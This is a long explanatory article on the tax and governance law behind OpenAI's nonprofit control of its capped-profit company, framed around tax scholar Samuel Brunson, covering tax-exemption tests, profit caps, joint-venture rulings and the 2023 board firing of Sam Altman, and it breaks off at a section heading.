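# Samuel D. Brunson on OpenAI's Nonprofit Control, Capped-Profit Company and Tax Exemption

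## Brunson's writing on OpenAI and the structure it describes

Samuel D. Brunson is a professor of tax law at Loyola University Chicago who studies how the federal income tax treats nonprofit organizations. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is an unusual case for that field. It began in 2015 as a charity, OpenAI, Inc., which paid no federal income tax and could take tax-deductible gifts. From 2019 the charity controlled a business that raised billions of dollars from investors and promised them a return capped at a fixed multiple of their investment. In October 2025 a restructuring replaced that business with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit, and the charity took the name OpenAI Foundation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New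 York Times report that the foundation now has $167 billion, the most of any charity in the United States. Tax lawyers and state regulators have had to ask how a charity can run such a business and who is supposed to gain from it.

Brunson joined the law faculty at Loyola University Chicago in 2009, after working as a tax associate at the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher in New York. He is Georgia Reithal Professor of Law and associate dean for academic affairs, according to his faculty profile, *Samuel D. Brunson*. The profile lists among his subjects how the income tax "both regulates and fails to regulate tax-exempt organizations". Much of his work concerns religion, including the books *God and the IRS* (2018) and *Between the Temple and the Tax Collector* (2025), and several articles deal with the ban on charities taking part in election campaigns. Loyola's list of his publications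 includes no title on OpenAI, and searches under his name found no post, opinion piece or interview by him on the company.

Two items on the list come close to the subject. One is a 2023 article on the tax status of decentralized autonomous organizations, whose title compares them with limited liability companies, the legal form OpenAI used to build its business. The other is a 2020 article on universities and tax exemption that Brunson wrote with Ellen Aprill. Aprill later wrote about OpenAI with two other nonprofit lawyers, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024).

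### Nonprofit status and tax exemption

"Nonprofit" is a term of state law and "tax-exempt" a term of federal law, and an organization can be nonprofit without being tax-exempt. Founders create a nonprofit corporation by filing a certificate with a state, as OpenAI's did in Delaware. The corporation may earn more than it spends, but no one is entitled to the surplus. The economist Luigi Zingales, a host of Chicago Booth's podcast episode *Profit or Purpose*, describes the original OpenAI as a non-stock corporation with no owners or shareholders, whose board was responsible for ensuring that its assets and work served the public.

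Darryll K. Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, explains the position of such a board in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions*. The people who run a charity have legal duties toward its assets and no right to profit from them. Jones calls taxpayers the real owners because they subsidized the assets through exemption and deductions. That is a fair account of who paid, but it gives an ordinary taxpayer little to act on because enforcement is up to public officials. Fortune (2024) names the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates.

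The IRS grants tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code to organizations with religious, educational, charitable, scientific and a few other purposes, including testing for public safety. OpenAI applied for this exemption in 2016. According to Thalia Beaty (2024) of the Associated Press, OpenAI wrote in its application that regularly sharing its research with the public was central to its mission, that it would release software under open source licenses, and that it meant to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed.

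The status brings two main benefits. The charity pays no federal income tax on what it earns from its exempt work, and its donors can deduct their gifts. A donor taxed at 37 percent who deducts a $1 million gift saves $370,000, so the Treasury in effect pays for more than a third of the gift.

In return, the charity must pursue its exempt purpose. None of its earnings may pass to insiders such as directors and officers (private inurement), and any gain to outsiders (private benefit) must be no more than incidental to that purpose. It must stay out of election campaigns and, in most cases, file a public return, Form 990, every year. Its assets must also stay in charitable use. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* explains that federal law requires an exempt Delaware charity to state in its certificate of incorporation that, on dissolution, whatever remains after debts goes to another 501(c)(3)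 organization or to a government for public purposes. Critics have argued that OpenAI, Inc. broke these conditions. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) rejects that charge as legally unsound.

Federal tax law and state corporate law overlap, but neither depends on the other. If the IRS revoked OpenAI, Inc.'s exemption, the corporation would still exist in Delaware, with the same stated purpose and the same duties on its directors. The board could breach those duties without prompting IRS action. It would also have to follow the charity's bylaws and state procedures to change its purpose or dissolve it. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog post, those procedures typically require notice to regulators.

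### Why the charity started a company

OpenAI's founders and backers, among them Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, pledged $1 billion in 2015. The charity received about $130 million. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that gifts and grants would not pay for the research they planned. OpenAI wrote in *Our structure* that it created a new subsidiary to "help us scale our research and deployment efforts".

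Part of the obstacle was that OpenAI, Inc. had no shares to sell. It could ask for donations or borrow, but it needed a subsidiary to offer investors a part of future profits and to give its engineers the equity that a rival company would.

Charities owned businesses long before OpenAI's did. Alliance for Justice's *OpenAI and the Pairing of Charities with For-profit LLCs* cites The Nature Conservancy, which controls an impact investment unit called NatureVest. It also gives a tax reason for such arrangements, which is that a charity that runs a highly profitable business directly can owe tax on the income if the business is not sufficiently related to its exempt purpose. OpenAI differs from these examples in how large the business is relative to the charity. The charity's 2023 tax return shows gross receipts of $5,363,248. Ben Parr's *You Can Separate a For-Profit Company From a Nonprofit*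 says that late that year the business was bringing in revenue at a pace of more than $1 billion a year. For 2024, ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax filings lists the charity's revenue as $691,000, its expenses as $7.78 million and its total assets as $14.7 million. Those assets are a tiny fraction of the $167 billion of December 2026, which suggests that the charity's accounts recorded little of the value of its position.

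Tax filings examined in TechCrunch's *The nonprofits accelerating Sam Altman's AI vision* (2023) indicate that the charity kept control of all its financial assets, tens of millions of dollars, and spent none of them on setting up the company. This doesn't establish what happened to the research, software and staff, which were worth far more to a new AI company than the cash. Beaty points out that the value of the intellectual property, and whether it belonged to the charity or the subsidiary, could become important in any later change of structure.

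### The entities in November 2023

OpenAI's business had taken its mature form by November 2023, when the charity's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. A chart in the law review article *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025) shows four OpenAI entities, with separate lines for ownership and control.

OpenAI, Inc. stood at the top. Nobody owned it, and its board of directors controlled it.

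OpenAI GP LLC was directly below the charity, which wholly owned it. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a flexible form of business whose members decide by contract who manages it and who receives what. "GP" stands for general partner, the company's role when the business started in 2019 as a limited partnership. In a limited partnership, the general partner runs the business and the limited partners mostly supply money. The charity still controlled the business through OpenAI GP LLC.

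A holding company alongside it pooled the interests of the charity, the employees and most outside investors. The charity owned part of the holding company, and OpenAI GP LLC controlled it.

OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company, was at the bottom of the structure. The holding company was its majority owner. Microsoft's stake, labeled a minority economic interest on the chart, gave it a claim on profits but no power over management. OpenAI GP LLC also controlled OpenAI Global.

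| Entity | Owner | Controller | Who could draw profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. | Nobody | Its board of directors | Nobody; any surplus had to serve the charitable purpose |
| OpenAI GP LLC | OpenAI, Inc. | OpenAI, Inc. | No outside investor |
| Holding company | OpenAI, Inc., employees and other investors | OpenAI GP LLC | Employees and investors up to their caps; OpenAI, Inc. |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | The holding company (majority) and Microsoft (minority economic interest) | OpenAI GP LLC | Microsoft up to its cap; the holding company; OpenAI, Inc. above the caps |

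The board could therefore direct the business without a vote of the investors. When the board made a decision, OpenAI, Inc. instructed the company it wholly owned, and that company directed OpenAI Global. An investor could hold a large share of the economic interest and have no say in who ran the business. This is why Microsoft, which had committed billions of dollars, could not tell OpenAI what to do, as Confino (2023) describes in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*.

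The chart simplifies the structure by showing three for-profit OpenAI entities. Musk's 2024 lawsuit names seven, according to Axios' *Musk vs. OpenAI* (2024). The additional companies make the paperwork more complicated but have less effect on the principle behind the structure.

No single piece of OpenAI's structure was legally new. Peter Bull, in *On OpenAI's Entity Structure and Governance*, recalls that his wife, a tax attorney, rolled her eyes when she heard that OpenAI had invented a new kind of entity, because only legislators can do that. "Capped-profit company" is OpenAI's own name for an ordinary LLC with an unusual contract. The combination was new, and Gad Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, treats it as a leading example of designs that divide control and cash flow among founders, investors and others so that the public interest ranks above profit. OpenAI's structure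 gave all control to the charity, but the cash flow was harder to divide.

### How the profit cap worked

For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake would have earned $3 billion without the cap, the other $2 billion would go to OpenAI, Inc.

In general, let *I* be the sum invested, *c* the multiple and *X* what the stake would earn with no cap. The investor receives the smaller of *X* and *cI*. The charity receives *X* − *cI* if that is above zero, and otherwise nothing from that stake. If the same $10 million had earned $400 million, a fortyfold return that would be very successful by venture capital standards, the investor would have kept all of it.

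So the charity's claim had value mainly if OpenAI became enormously successful. OpenAI's leaders designed it that way. They argued in 2019 that a company which built artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most valuable work at least as well as people) could create far more wealth than it needed to promise investors, and that the excess should belong to the public. Not For Private Gain, an open letter of May 2025 against OpenAI's restructuring plans, lists the nonprofit's right to profits above the cap among the safeguards of the old structure. A cap of a hundred times the original investment would limit almost no investor's returns in ordinary circumstances, but it would reduce them greatly if OpenAI achieved the extraordinary success it said it was working toward.

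The cap limited investors' returns but set no minimum. Chan Loui writes in ProMarket that the company could put any or all of its cash flow back into research and owed investors no distributions. It still attracted an estimated $20 billion or more on these terms. Withholding distributions also affected the charity, which could receive nothing above the caps until the company had paid investors up to them.

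Later rounds generally had lower caps. At a cap of ten times the investment, the $10 million stake from the example would return at most $100 million, and $2.9 billion of the $3 billion would go to the charity. Even with a lower cap, though, a much larger investment can return a large sum to the investor before the charity receives any excess. Press reports put Microsoft's investment at about $13 billion and its cap at an estimated ten times that amount. On those figures, Microsoft could receive $130 billion before its stake yielded any excess for OpenAI, Inc. Investors then valued the whole company at $80 billion to $90 billion.

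The multiples could also change. Press reports in 2023 said the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. Applied to the first-round stake above, such a rise would lift the ceiling from $1 billion to $1.2 billion in the first year and to about $3.6 billion after seven increases. The investor would then be entitled to the full $3 billion, and the charity would get nothing instead of $2 billion, even with the cap still in place. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap before this could happen.

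## How a tax-exempt charity can control a profit-making business

Section 501(c)(3) does not require a charity to cap what investors earn from a business it controls. OpenAI chose the cap and wrote it into its contracts. Whether OpenAI, Inc. could keep its tax exemption depended on other things, mainly the purpose of the business, who gained from it, and the terms on which the charity shared it with investors. Nonprofit lawyers who have written about the company broadly accept that a charity may raise capital this way, but they disagree about how much these conditions restrain anyone in practice.

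### The organizational and operational tests

Treasury Regulation 1.501(c)(3)-1 sets two tests for exemption, one about a charity's documents and one about its conduct. Under the organizational test, the founding documents must limit the charity to exempt purposes, allow only an insubstantial amount of other activity, and commit its assets to exempt purposes if it dissolves. OpenAI, Inc. had little difficulty with this test. Benjamin Leff, a nonprofit law scholar who wrote about Musk's 2024 lawsuit for ProMarket, quotes OpenAI's stated aim of developing AI "for the public benefit" and not "for the private gain of any person".

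The operational test is harder to apply. A charity must engage primarily in activities that accomplish an exempt purpose, and it must serve a public rather than a private interest. The Supreme Court read similar language strictly in *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), holding that a single substantial non-exempt purpose disqualifies an organization from exemption, however many exempt purposes it also has.

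The regulation lets a charity run a trade or business as a substantial part of its activities if the business furthers the charity's exempt purpose. In *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, Jones takes this to mean that the amount of profit doesn't matter, since otherwise Harvard would lose its exemption. Jones is right about the amount of profit, but Harvard, unlike OpenAI's capped-profit company, has no investors who expect a share of its surplus.

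The regulation also denies a charity exemption as a scientific organization if it keeps more than an insubstantial part of the patents, copyrights, processes or formulae from its research and does not make them available to the public. An exclusive license is acceptable if it is the only practicable way to put the invention to public use. Jones reports that Microsoft gained exclusive licensing of OpenAI's scientific output through its investment.

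OpenAI could answer that its purpose was never just to publish research, and that offering ChatGPT for free spreads the benefit of AI more widely than papers would. Leff adds that the founding documents did not explicitly require OpenAI to keep its products open source, which left the choice to the independent directors. Leff's point is a good answer to a donor who expected open source software, but a weaker one to the regulation, which applies whatever the founding documents say.

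### Insiders, investors and employees

Leff explains that private inurement requires an insider, meaning someone in a position to influence the charity, and an excessive benefit to that person. Altman was an insider because he was chief executive and sat on the board. The law allowed OpenAI to pay him, and even to give him a share of profits, but no more than a person without his influence would have obtained in the same transaction.

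The IRS can punish inurement without revoking the charity's exemption. Under section 4958 of the tax code, an insider who takes an excess benefit must return it and pay a tax of 25 percent of the excess. An insider who does not return it owes a further tax of 200 percent of the excess. An insider overpaid by $10 million would therefore owe $2.5 million on top of the repayment, and another $20 million for failing to repay. Directors who knowingly approved the payment can also owe a tax.

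OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 reports no such transaction. It lists eight of the charity's nine voting directors as independent and attributes Altman's pay to a related organization. It also discloses that three of the listed current or former leaders and senior staff took part in an equity arrangement consisting of "profits interests" in a related company. A profits interest gives its holder part of the company's future growth but would pay nothing if the company liquidated on the day of the grant, so it is hard to judge at the time whether the benefit is excessive. Leff thinks an IRS or state investigation of inurement at OpenAI might be appropriate, though he sees no obvious failing in the law itself.

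Leff concludes that Microsoft's profits cannot be inurement, because Microsoft was an investor that did not formally control the venture. That is probably right, but section 4958 defines an insider by "substantial influence" over the charity's affairs, and a company can have influence without a board seat or a vote. If Microsoft had such influence, the stricter rule could apply to it too.

Microsoft and most employees are outsiders, so the limit on private benefit applies to them. The Tax Court applied that limit to a school for political campaign workers in *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner* (1989). The school's earnings did not go to the people who ran it, but nearly all its graduates worked for Republican candidates. The court upheld the IRS's refusal of exemption because the party and its candidates benefited more than incidentally. The only penalty the IRS can apply for private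 benefit is loss of exemption. Leff thinks the law is deliberately lenient about benefits to outsiders, with close regulation of insiders but mostly leaving financially independent directors to decide what to give outsiders.

According to Handwerger, an accounting lecturer, both doctrines were central to Musk's claim when it came to trial in 2026 (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026).

### Why legal form matters

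Tax law normally treats a corporation as separate from its owners. If a charity owns shares in a corporation, it holds them as an investment, and the corporation's activities don't count as the charity's unless the corporation is a sham or acts as the charity's agent. A partnership pays no income tax and allocates its profits to its partners. When the IRS applies the operational test, it treats the partnership's activities as the partners' activities.

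If a limited liability company has two or more owners, the IRS taxes it as a partnership unless the company elects to be taxed as a corporation. If it has one owner, the IRS disregards the company for tax purposes and treats its business as the owner's.

These rules mattered a great deal to OpenAI, Inc., because it did little besides make a few million dollars in grants and control the company. If the company's activities counted as the charity's own, and the company mainly served its investors, the charity would fail the operational test.

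OpenAI's 2024 return lists OpenAI Global, LLC, the company in which Microsoft invested, and the holding company above it as partnerships for tax purposes. OpenAI GP LLC, through which the charity exercised control, is a disregarded entity, so for tax purposes the charity itself was managing OpenAI Global. Two other companies, OpenAI LLC and OAI Corporation, are C corporations, which pay their own income tax.

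On those facts alone, OpenAI Global's activities would seem to pass up to the charity. But the return also describes a structure in which the subsidiaries' activities "would not flow through to the Organization". The usual way to achieve this is to place a corporation, called a blocker, between a partnership and its tax-exempt owner, so that the partnership's income and activities are attributed to the corporation instead of the owner. The return does not identify a blocker. OAI Corporation is the most likely one, because the holding company controlled it and could have used it to hold its stake in OpenAI Global. Brunson published a law review article on blocker corporations and tax-exempt investments in 2012.

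A blocker would not have settled every question, because the charity still managed OpenAI Global through an entity that tax law ignores and still had the right to profits above the caps. Control helps a charity under the rules on joint ventures, but running a subsidiary corporation too closely gives the IRS more reason to treat the subsidiary's activities as the charity's own. OpenAI's lawyers appear to have prepared for both arguments. On its return, the charity disclosed that it had no written policy on joint ventures, but it listed its safeguards: control of the subsidiaries, governing documents that put exempt purposes ahead of profit, the barrier against flow-through, and contracts with the charity on terms at arm's length or better.

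The question became much less important in October 2025, when the business became a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI explains. Aprill writes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the charity remains a public charity.

### The tax on unrelated business income

The tax on unrelated business income applies only to a trade or business that the charity carries on regularly. Congress enacted the tax in 1950, after alumni of New York University's law school acquired a macaroni company for the school's benefit and claimed that its profits were exempt. A business counts as related only if the activity itself contributes importantly to the charity's purpose, so selling macaroni is unrelated to education even if the profits are spent on a school.

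OpenAI's business is much closer to its charity's purpose than making macaroni is to legal education. If the purpose is to spread the benefits of AI, selling access to ChatGPT arguably advances it. But a contract to supply software to a bank looks much like one any other software company would sign. Under the regulations, it also matters whether a business is larger than the exempt purpose reasonably requires.

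How a charity receives business income affects who pays the tax on it. Suppose the charity's share of profits from an unrelated business is $100 million. If the money comes directly from a partnership, the charity owes about $21 million at the federal corporate rate of 21 percent. If a blocker corporation sits between the charity and the partnership, the blocker pays the $21 million and can pass the remaining $79 million to the charity as a dividend, which is normally tax-free to the charity. The Treasury collects the same amount either way, but the blocker separates the charity from the business.

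OpenAI's 2024 return reports no unrelated business income. This is weak evidence that the IRS would regard the business as related to the charity's purpose, because a blocker corporation or business losses could also explain the zero. Jones cites a New York Times report that the company expected to lose roughly $5 billion in 2024.

### The hospital cases and the control test

The IRS once argued that a charity could never serve as general partner to profit-seeking investors. It lost that argument in *Plumstead Theatre Society v. Commissioner* (1980), which involved a nonprofit theater company that sold interests in a play to raise money. The Tax Court ruled that the company qualified for exemption, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed the decision in 1982. Courts had accepted private investment in charitable work for some years before 1998, when Jones says the law accepted it. That year the IRS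 issued Revenue Ruling 98-15, its guidance for charities that put their whole operation into a joint venture.

Nonprofit hospitals needed capital in the 1990s, and for-profit chains were offering it. The ruling describes two examples. In each, a nonprofit hospital transfers all its operating assets to a new LLC, taxed as a partnership, that it owns with a for-profit company. Each owner's interest equals the value of its contribution, and profits are divided in proportion. Both nonprofits plan to spend their share on grants for health care.

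The IRS approved one venture in which the charity chose three of the five board members and the governing documents put the health of the community above the owners' financial interests. An independent company managed the venture's hospital under a contract that the venture's board controlled.

It refused the other arrangement, in which the charity and the for-profit company each chose three board members. The charity could block decisions but needed a vote from the company's side to start a new service for the community. The documents did not require charity to come before profit. A subsidiary of the for-profit company managed the hospital and could renew its own contract, and the chief executive and chief financial officer had worked for the for-profit company.

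The IRS assumed that a charity in control would use the venture for charitable ends and that a profit-seeking partner with a veto might not. It did not compare how much charity care the two hospitals would provide, and the division of profits made no difference because it was the same at both. Leff describes the reasoning as a presumption in favor of disinterested decision makers, with very little government review of their decisions.

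*St. David's Health Care System v. United States* (2003) concerned a charity in Austin, Texas, that had put its hospitals into a partnership with HCA, a for-profit chain. The charity owned about 46 percent, each side chose half the board, and an HCA subsidiary managed the hospitals. The IRS revoked the charity's exemption. St. David's won in the district court by pointing to the care its hospitals gave the community, but the Fifth Circuit set that judgment aside. It held that such care was not enough if the charity had ceded control. The charity had some real powers, including the power to remove the partnership's chief executive, so the appeals court sent the case back for trial. In 2004 a jury found for St. David's.

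The verdict means that a charity doesn't always lose its exemption when it splits a board equally with a for-profit partner. But the appeals court said that either formal or effective control by the for-profit partner counts against the charity, so a charity cannot rely on its formal structure alone. That part of the case may matter more for OpenAI.

### The test applied to OpenAI and Microsoft

On paper, OpenAI's arrangement gave the charity more power than the venture the IRS approved.

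| | Approved hospital venture | Refused hospital venture | OpenAI Global, LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Charity chose three of five board members | Charity and company chose three members each | Charity had control through OpenAI GP LLC; Microsoft had no vote |
| Stated priority | Community health before profit | None | OpenAI's mission before profit |
| Management | Independent company | Subsidiary of the for-profit owner | OpenAI's executives, whom the charity's board could dismiss |
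| Division of profits | In proportion to contributions | In proportion to contributions | Investors and employees up to their caps; charity through its own capped stake and everything above the caps |

Leff reaches the same conclusion and thinks OpenAI's lawyers gave the independent directors such clear control because of the IRS's test. He considers the board's legal power to dismiss Altman over Microsoft's objection the best evidence that the structure was proper. That legal power doesn't settle whether the directors could use it and keep their seats.

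In the hospital ruling, each side's share matched what it put in, so the charity could not lose value by joining. OpenAI's profits were divided by a more complicated formula, and its fairness depended on what the charity's research, software and other assets were worth in 2019. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), OpenAI states that the charity transferred certain assets to the company in exchange for a capped stake, in addition to its right to profits above the caps. OpenAI says the stake represented the assets' fair market value, as established by an independent valuation, but does not give the figure. If the valuation was too low, the investors received a benefit from the charity before the company had earned anything.

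The hospital comparison is also weak because OpenAI's charitable purpose is less clearly defined. Regulators have a fairly settled idea of what a charitable hospital does, such as keeping an emergency room open to everyone and treating patients on public insurance. A board that must ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" has far more room to call a decision charitable. Control therefore protects the charitable purpose less at OpenAI than at a hospital, even where the board has more legal power.

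### Whether the investors' gains were incidental

A private benefit is incidental if it is a necessary consequence of the work that helps the public and is small relative to the public's gain. OpenAI has a good argument on necessity, since donations had fallen far short of what the research cost. Under Revenue Ruling 98-15, as Jones observes, a charity also need not prove that private investors are indispensable, only that their capital would help it serve the public better.

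The size of the benefit is much harder to assess. Jones argues that the law sets no practical limit on what a charity's investors may receive, as long as the charity keeps control and the profit is a by-product of its work. He told Fortune (2024) that profit and public purpose "aren't necessarily mutually exclusive". In his article, he calculates that Microsoft could expect up to $1.3 trillion and calls OpenAI's limit on investors' profits "theoretical, at best".

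That figure is probably ten times too high, because Jones applies the first investors' hundredfold cap to Microsoft, whose ceiling was nearer $130 billion on press estimates. The difference matters to his argument because a 13 percent claim on a company worth $1 trillion would reach the lower ceiling. By the 2026 trial, Handwerger could describe OpenAI as possibly worth more than $1 trillion. The cap looked theoretical in 2019, but it could have cost Microsoft money if it had survived.

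Jones's legal point holds at either figure. The investor in the approved hospital venture had no cap, so a return of $130 billion does not by itself break any rule. There is also no obvious way to decide whether $130 billion is small compared with the benefit of safe AI to everyone alive. A charity with a large enough stated purpose can make almost any private gain look incidental. The IRS avoids that comparison by asking who is in control.

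Jill Horwitz, of UCLA's law school, focuses on how a charity must use its control. *Changing OpenAI's nonprofit structure could have big consequences*, from the Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits, reports her view that the charitable purpose must prevail when the two sides of a joint venture conflict. This standard is stricter than the one Jones describes, because it makes the board's conduct in a dispute matter as much as its legal powers. Horwitz, Aprill and Chan Loui warned on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the company might put profit ahead of the charity's purpose, and that state and federal regulators had too little money to intervene effectively.

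In May 2025, OpenAI answered a petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations with a letter maintaining that the charity had always operated exclusively for its charitable purpose. It argued that private gains for investors and employees were not inurement or an improper private use of charitable assets. It said that employees' stakes served the mission because the company could not hire the necessary researchers without them, and that investors had clear notice that the mission came before any duty to make a profit.

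The letter's main comparison is with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, whose foundation controls a for-profit corporation that has worked with Google and Yahoo. The comparison is a poor one because Mozilla's foundation owns all of its corporation, so Google and Yahoo were customers with no claim on its profits. Mozilla's example supports the view that a charity may own a large taxable business, but has little bearing on how much a charity may let outside investors take from one.

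OpenAI's argument is stronger when it relies on control, and on the documents alone it would probably have won a dispute with the IRS under the 1998 ruling. No court has decided that question. In April 2025, California's Department of Justice refused Musk permission to sue on the state's behalf and left matters of federal exemption to "be determined by the Internal Revenue Service". Federal law generally forbids the IRS to disclose whether it is examining a particular charity.

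## What the firing and rehiring of Sam Altman showed about the board's duty

OpenAI's board used its control in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive without consulting any investors. Five days later, it had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The directors had clear legal authority to dismiss him, but it is less clear whether they had enough power to make the decision last. That uncertainty matters for any charity that relies on legal control of a business.

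### The five days

The board of OpenAI, Inc. had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the chair, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The three independent directors, who held no equity in the company, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

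At noon on Friday, November 17, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired, according to a post by Brockman that Fortune (2023) reported. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors' work, but it gave no example. The directors also removed Brockman as chair, and he quit the company the same day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard the news a minute before the public did, according to Confino.

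The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She pressed them to bring Altman back, and on November 19 they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. More than 700 of about 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Nadella said Microsoft would welcome them all. Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the firing and backed Altman's return.

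On November 21 the board agreed to rehire Altman. Altman and the technology executive Bret Taylor told the staff that the new board would consist of Taylor as chair, D'Angelo and the economist Larry Summers. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left, and Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer. Altman had no seat until March 2024, when he rejoined the board along with three new directors.

### What the later evidence changed

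Early coverage attributed the firing to a dispute over the pace of development. Confino cited a New York Times report that Sutskever thought Altman was bringing the technology to market too quickly. A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

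Testimony at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit mostly supports WilmerHale's finding. Toner said that the process began when Sutskever brought her serious concerns, and that a "pattern of behavior" led to the firing (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). McCauley spoke of resistance to oversight, lies and complaints from senior managers. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said in a deposition covered by Piedmont Exedra. Even Murati, who had wanted Altman back, testified that he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner had given an example in an earlier interview, saying that the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, according to Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024).

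The firing was also less sudden than it looked. Farrow and Marantz (2026), in the New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, report that Sutskever sent secret memos to three fellow directors that fall, and that they spent weeks discussing whether Altman and Brockman were fit to run the company. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI #16* that Sutskever had assembled seventy pages of Slack messages, which he sent in a disappearing format. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Sutskever told the court that he had been weighing his concerns for about a year.

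WilmerHale found that the directors fired Altman without a full inquiry and without giving him an opportunity to address their concerns. Altman testified that they told him he had not been consistently candid and refused to discuss why, as Lopatto (2026) reported.

Trust and safety are harder to separate than WilmerHale's findings suggest. Musk's lawyer contended at trial that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. A board responsible for safe AI depends on the chief executive to tell it what is safe, so if it can't believe him, it has a safety problem even if every product turns out to be harmless.

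The jury found for OpenAI in less than two hours, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern legal expert on jury ruling in OpenAI's favor* (2026). Its decision concerned when Musk had filed his suit, as an opinion column in Townhall points out, and did not settle any of this.

### What the directors owed, and to whom

Delaware law imposes duties of care and loyalty on corporate directors. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and courts generally find a breach only where directors were grossly negligent. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and in the corporation's interest, not their own or anyone else's. Directors of an ordinary company owe these duties to the corporation and its shareholders. A charity has no shareholders, so its directors must serve the purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation.

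The leading Delaware case is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a stock deal between a family foundation and members of the family that ran it. The state's Supreme Court held that those who control a charitable corporation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". But it judged the directors under corporate law, which is more forgiving than trust law. Under corporate law, courts won't second-guess a decision that informed, disinterested directors made in good faith, even if it turned out badly. Directors therefore have a great deal of freedom in how they pursue a charity's goal, though they have little say in what that goal is.

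OpenAI's certificate commits the charity to developing and distributing AI technology that benefits the public, and to seeking to open source it "when applicable". In a CLS Blue Sky Blog post based on their 2024 article in Federal Tax Notes, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz write that the directors owe their duties to the nonprofit in light of that purpose. The three lawyers conclude that the directors acted responsibly if they were assessing whether Altman was managing the company to advance it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as Musk's paid expert, told the jury that a board may properly fire a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission.

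The directors' loyalty is fairly easy to defend, because the three independent directors had no equity that might sway them. Their care is more open to question. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without reading the merger agreement. OpenAI's directors had weeks of discussion and a long written file, which was probably enough to justify firing Altman.

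The directors prepared far less for what would follow the firing. WilmerHale found that they did not expect it to destabilize the company and gave key stakeholders no advance notice. It still concluded that the firing was within the board's broad discretion, though Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These two findings are consistent because the law allowed the directors to keep Altman or dismiss him.

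Schizer also criticized how the board handled Microsoft's $10 billion investment earlier in 2023. On the facts Musk's lawyers asked him to assume, he said, the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly evaluating what it received in return. If he is right, the more serious failure of care came months before the firing and attracted much less attention. *Oberly* requires directors to protect a charity's assets as well as its goals, and a board can neglect the assets without any conflict with its chief executive.

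The directors could not treat investors' losses as in themselves a reason to keep Altman. Delaware law makes the manager of a limited liability company a fiduciary for its members by default, but the members can limit or remove those duties by contract. OpenAI's operating agreement, which ranked the mission above profit, advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

Losses could still matter indirectly. The directors had to consider that the charity's work would suffer if the firing left the company unable to pay for computing power. When they dismissed Altman, employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Losing the researchers who had hoped to sell was a concern for the charity, though the lower share price itself was not.

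### Who could enforce the duty

Investors could not vote the directors out. Under the bylaws, only directors could elect or remove directors, which is common among nonprofits, as Godoy (2023) explains in *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes*. Alexander Reid, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told Godoy that only judges or state attorneys general could force the board to change. OpenAI says in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but that does not give members of the public a right to sue over it.

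Attorneys general have wide powers over charities, up to closing them down, though they usually act after finding fraud or an illegal conflict of interest. Sometimes their attention is enough to bring change, as in 2016, when the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey agreed to replace some board members after Pennsylvania's attorney general challenged its spending. Directors can also sue one another for neglecting their duties, so Sutskever may have been the only person outside government who could formally challenge the firing.

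Public enforcement is much slower than a staff revolt. An attorney general could later investigate whether the directors had improperly given in, but could not have stopped 700 people from resigning that week.

### Whether legal control was control in fact

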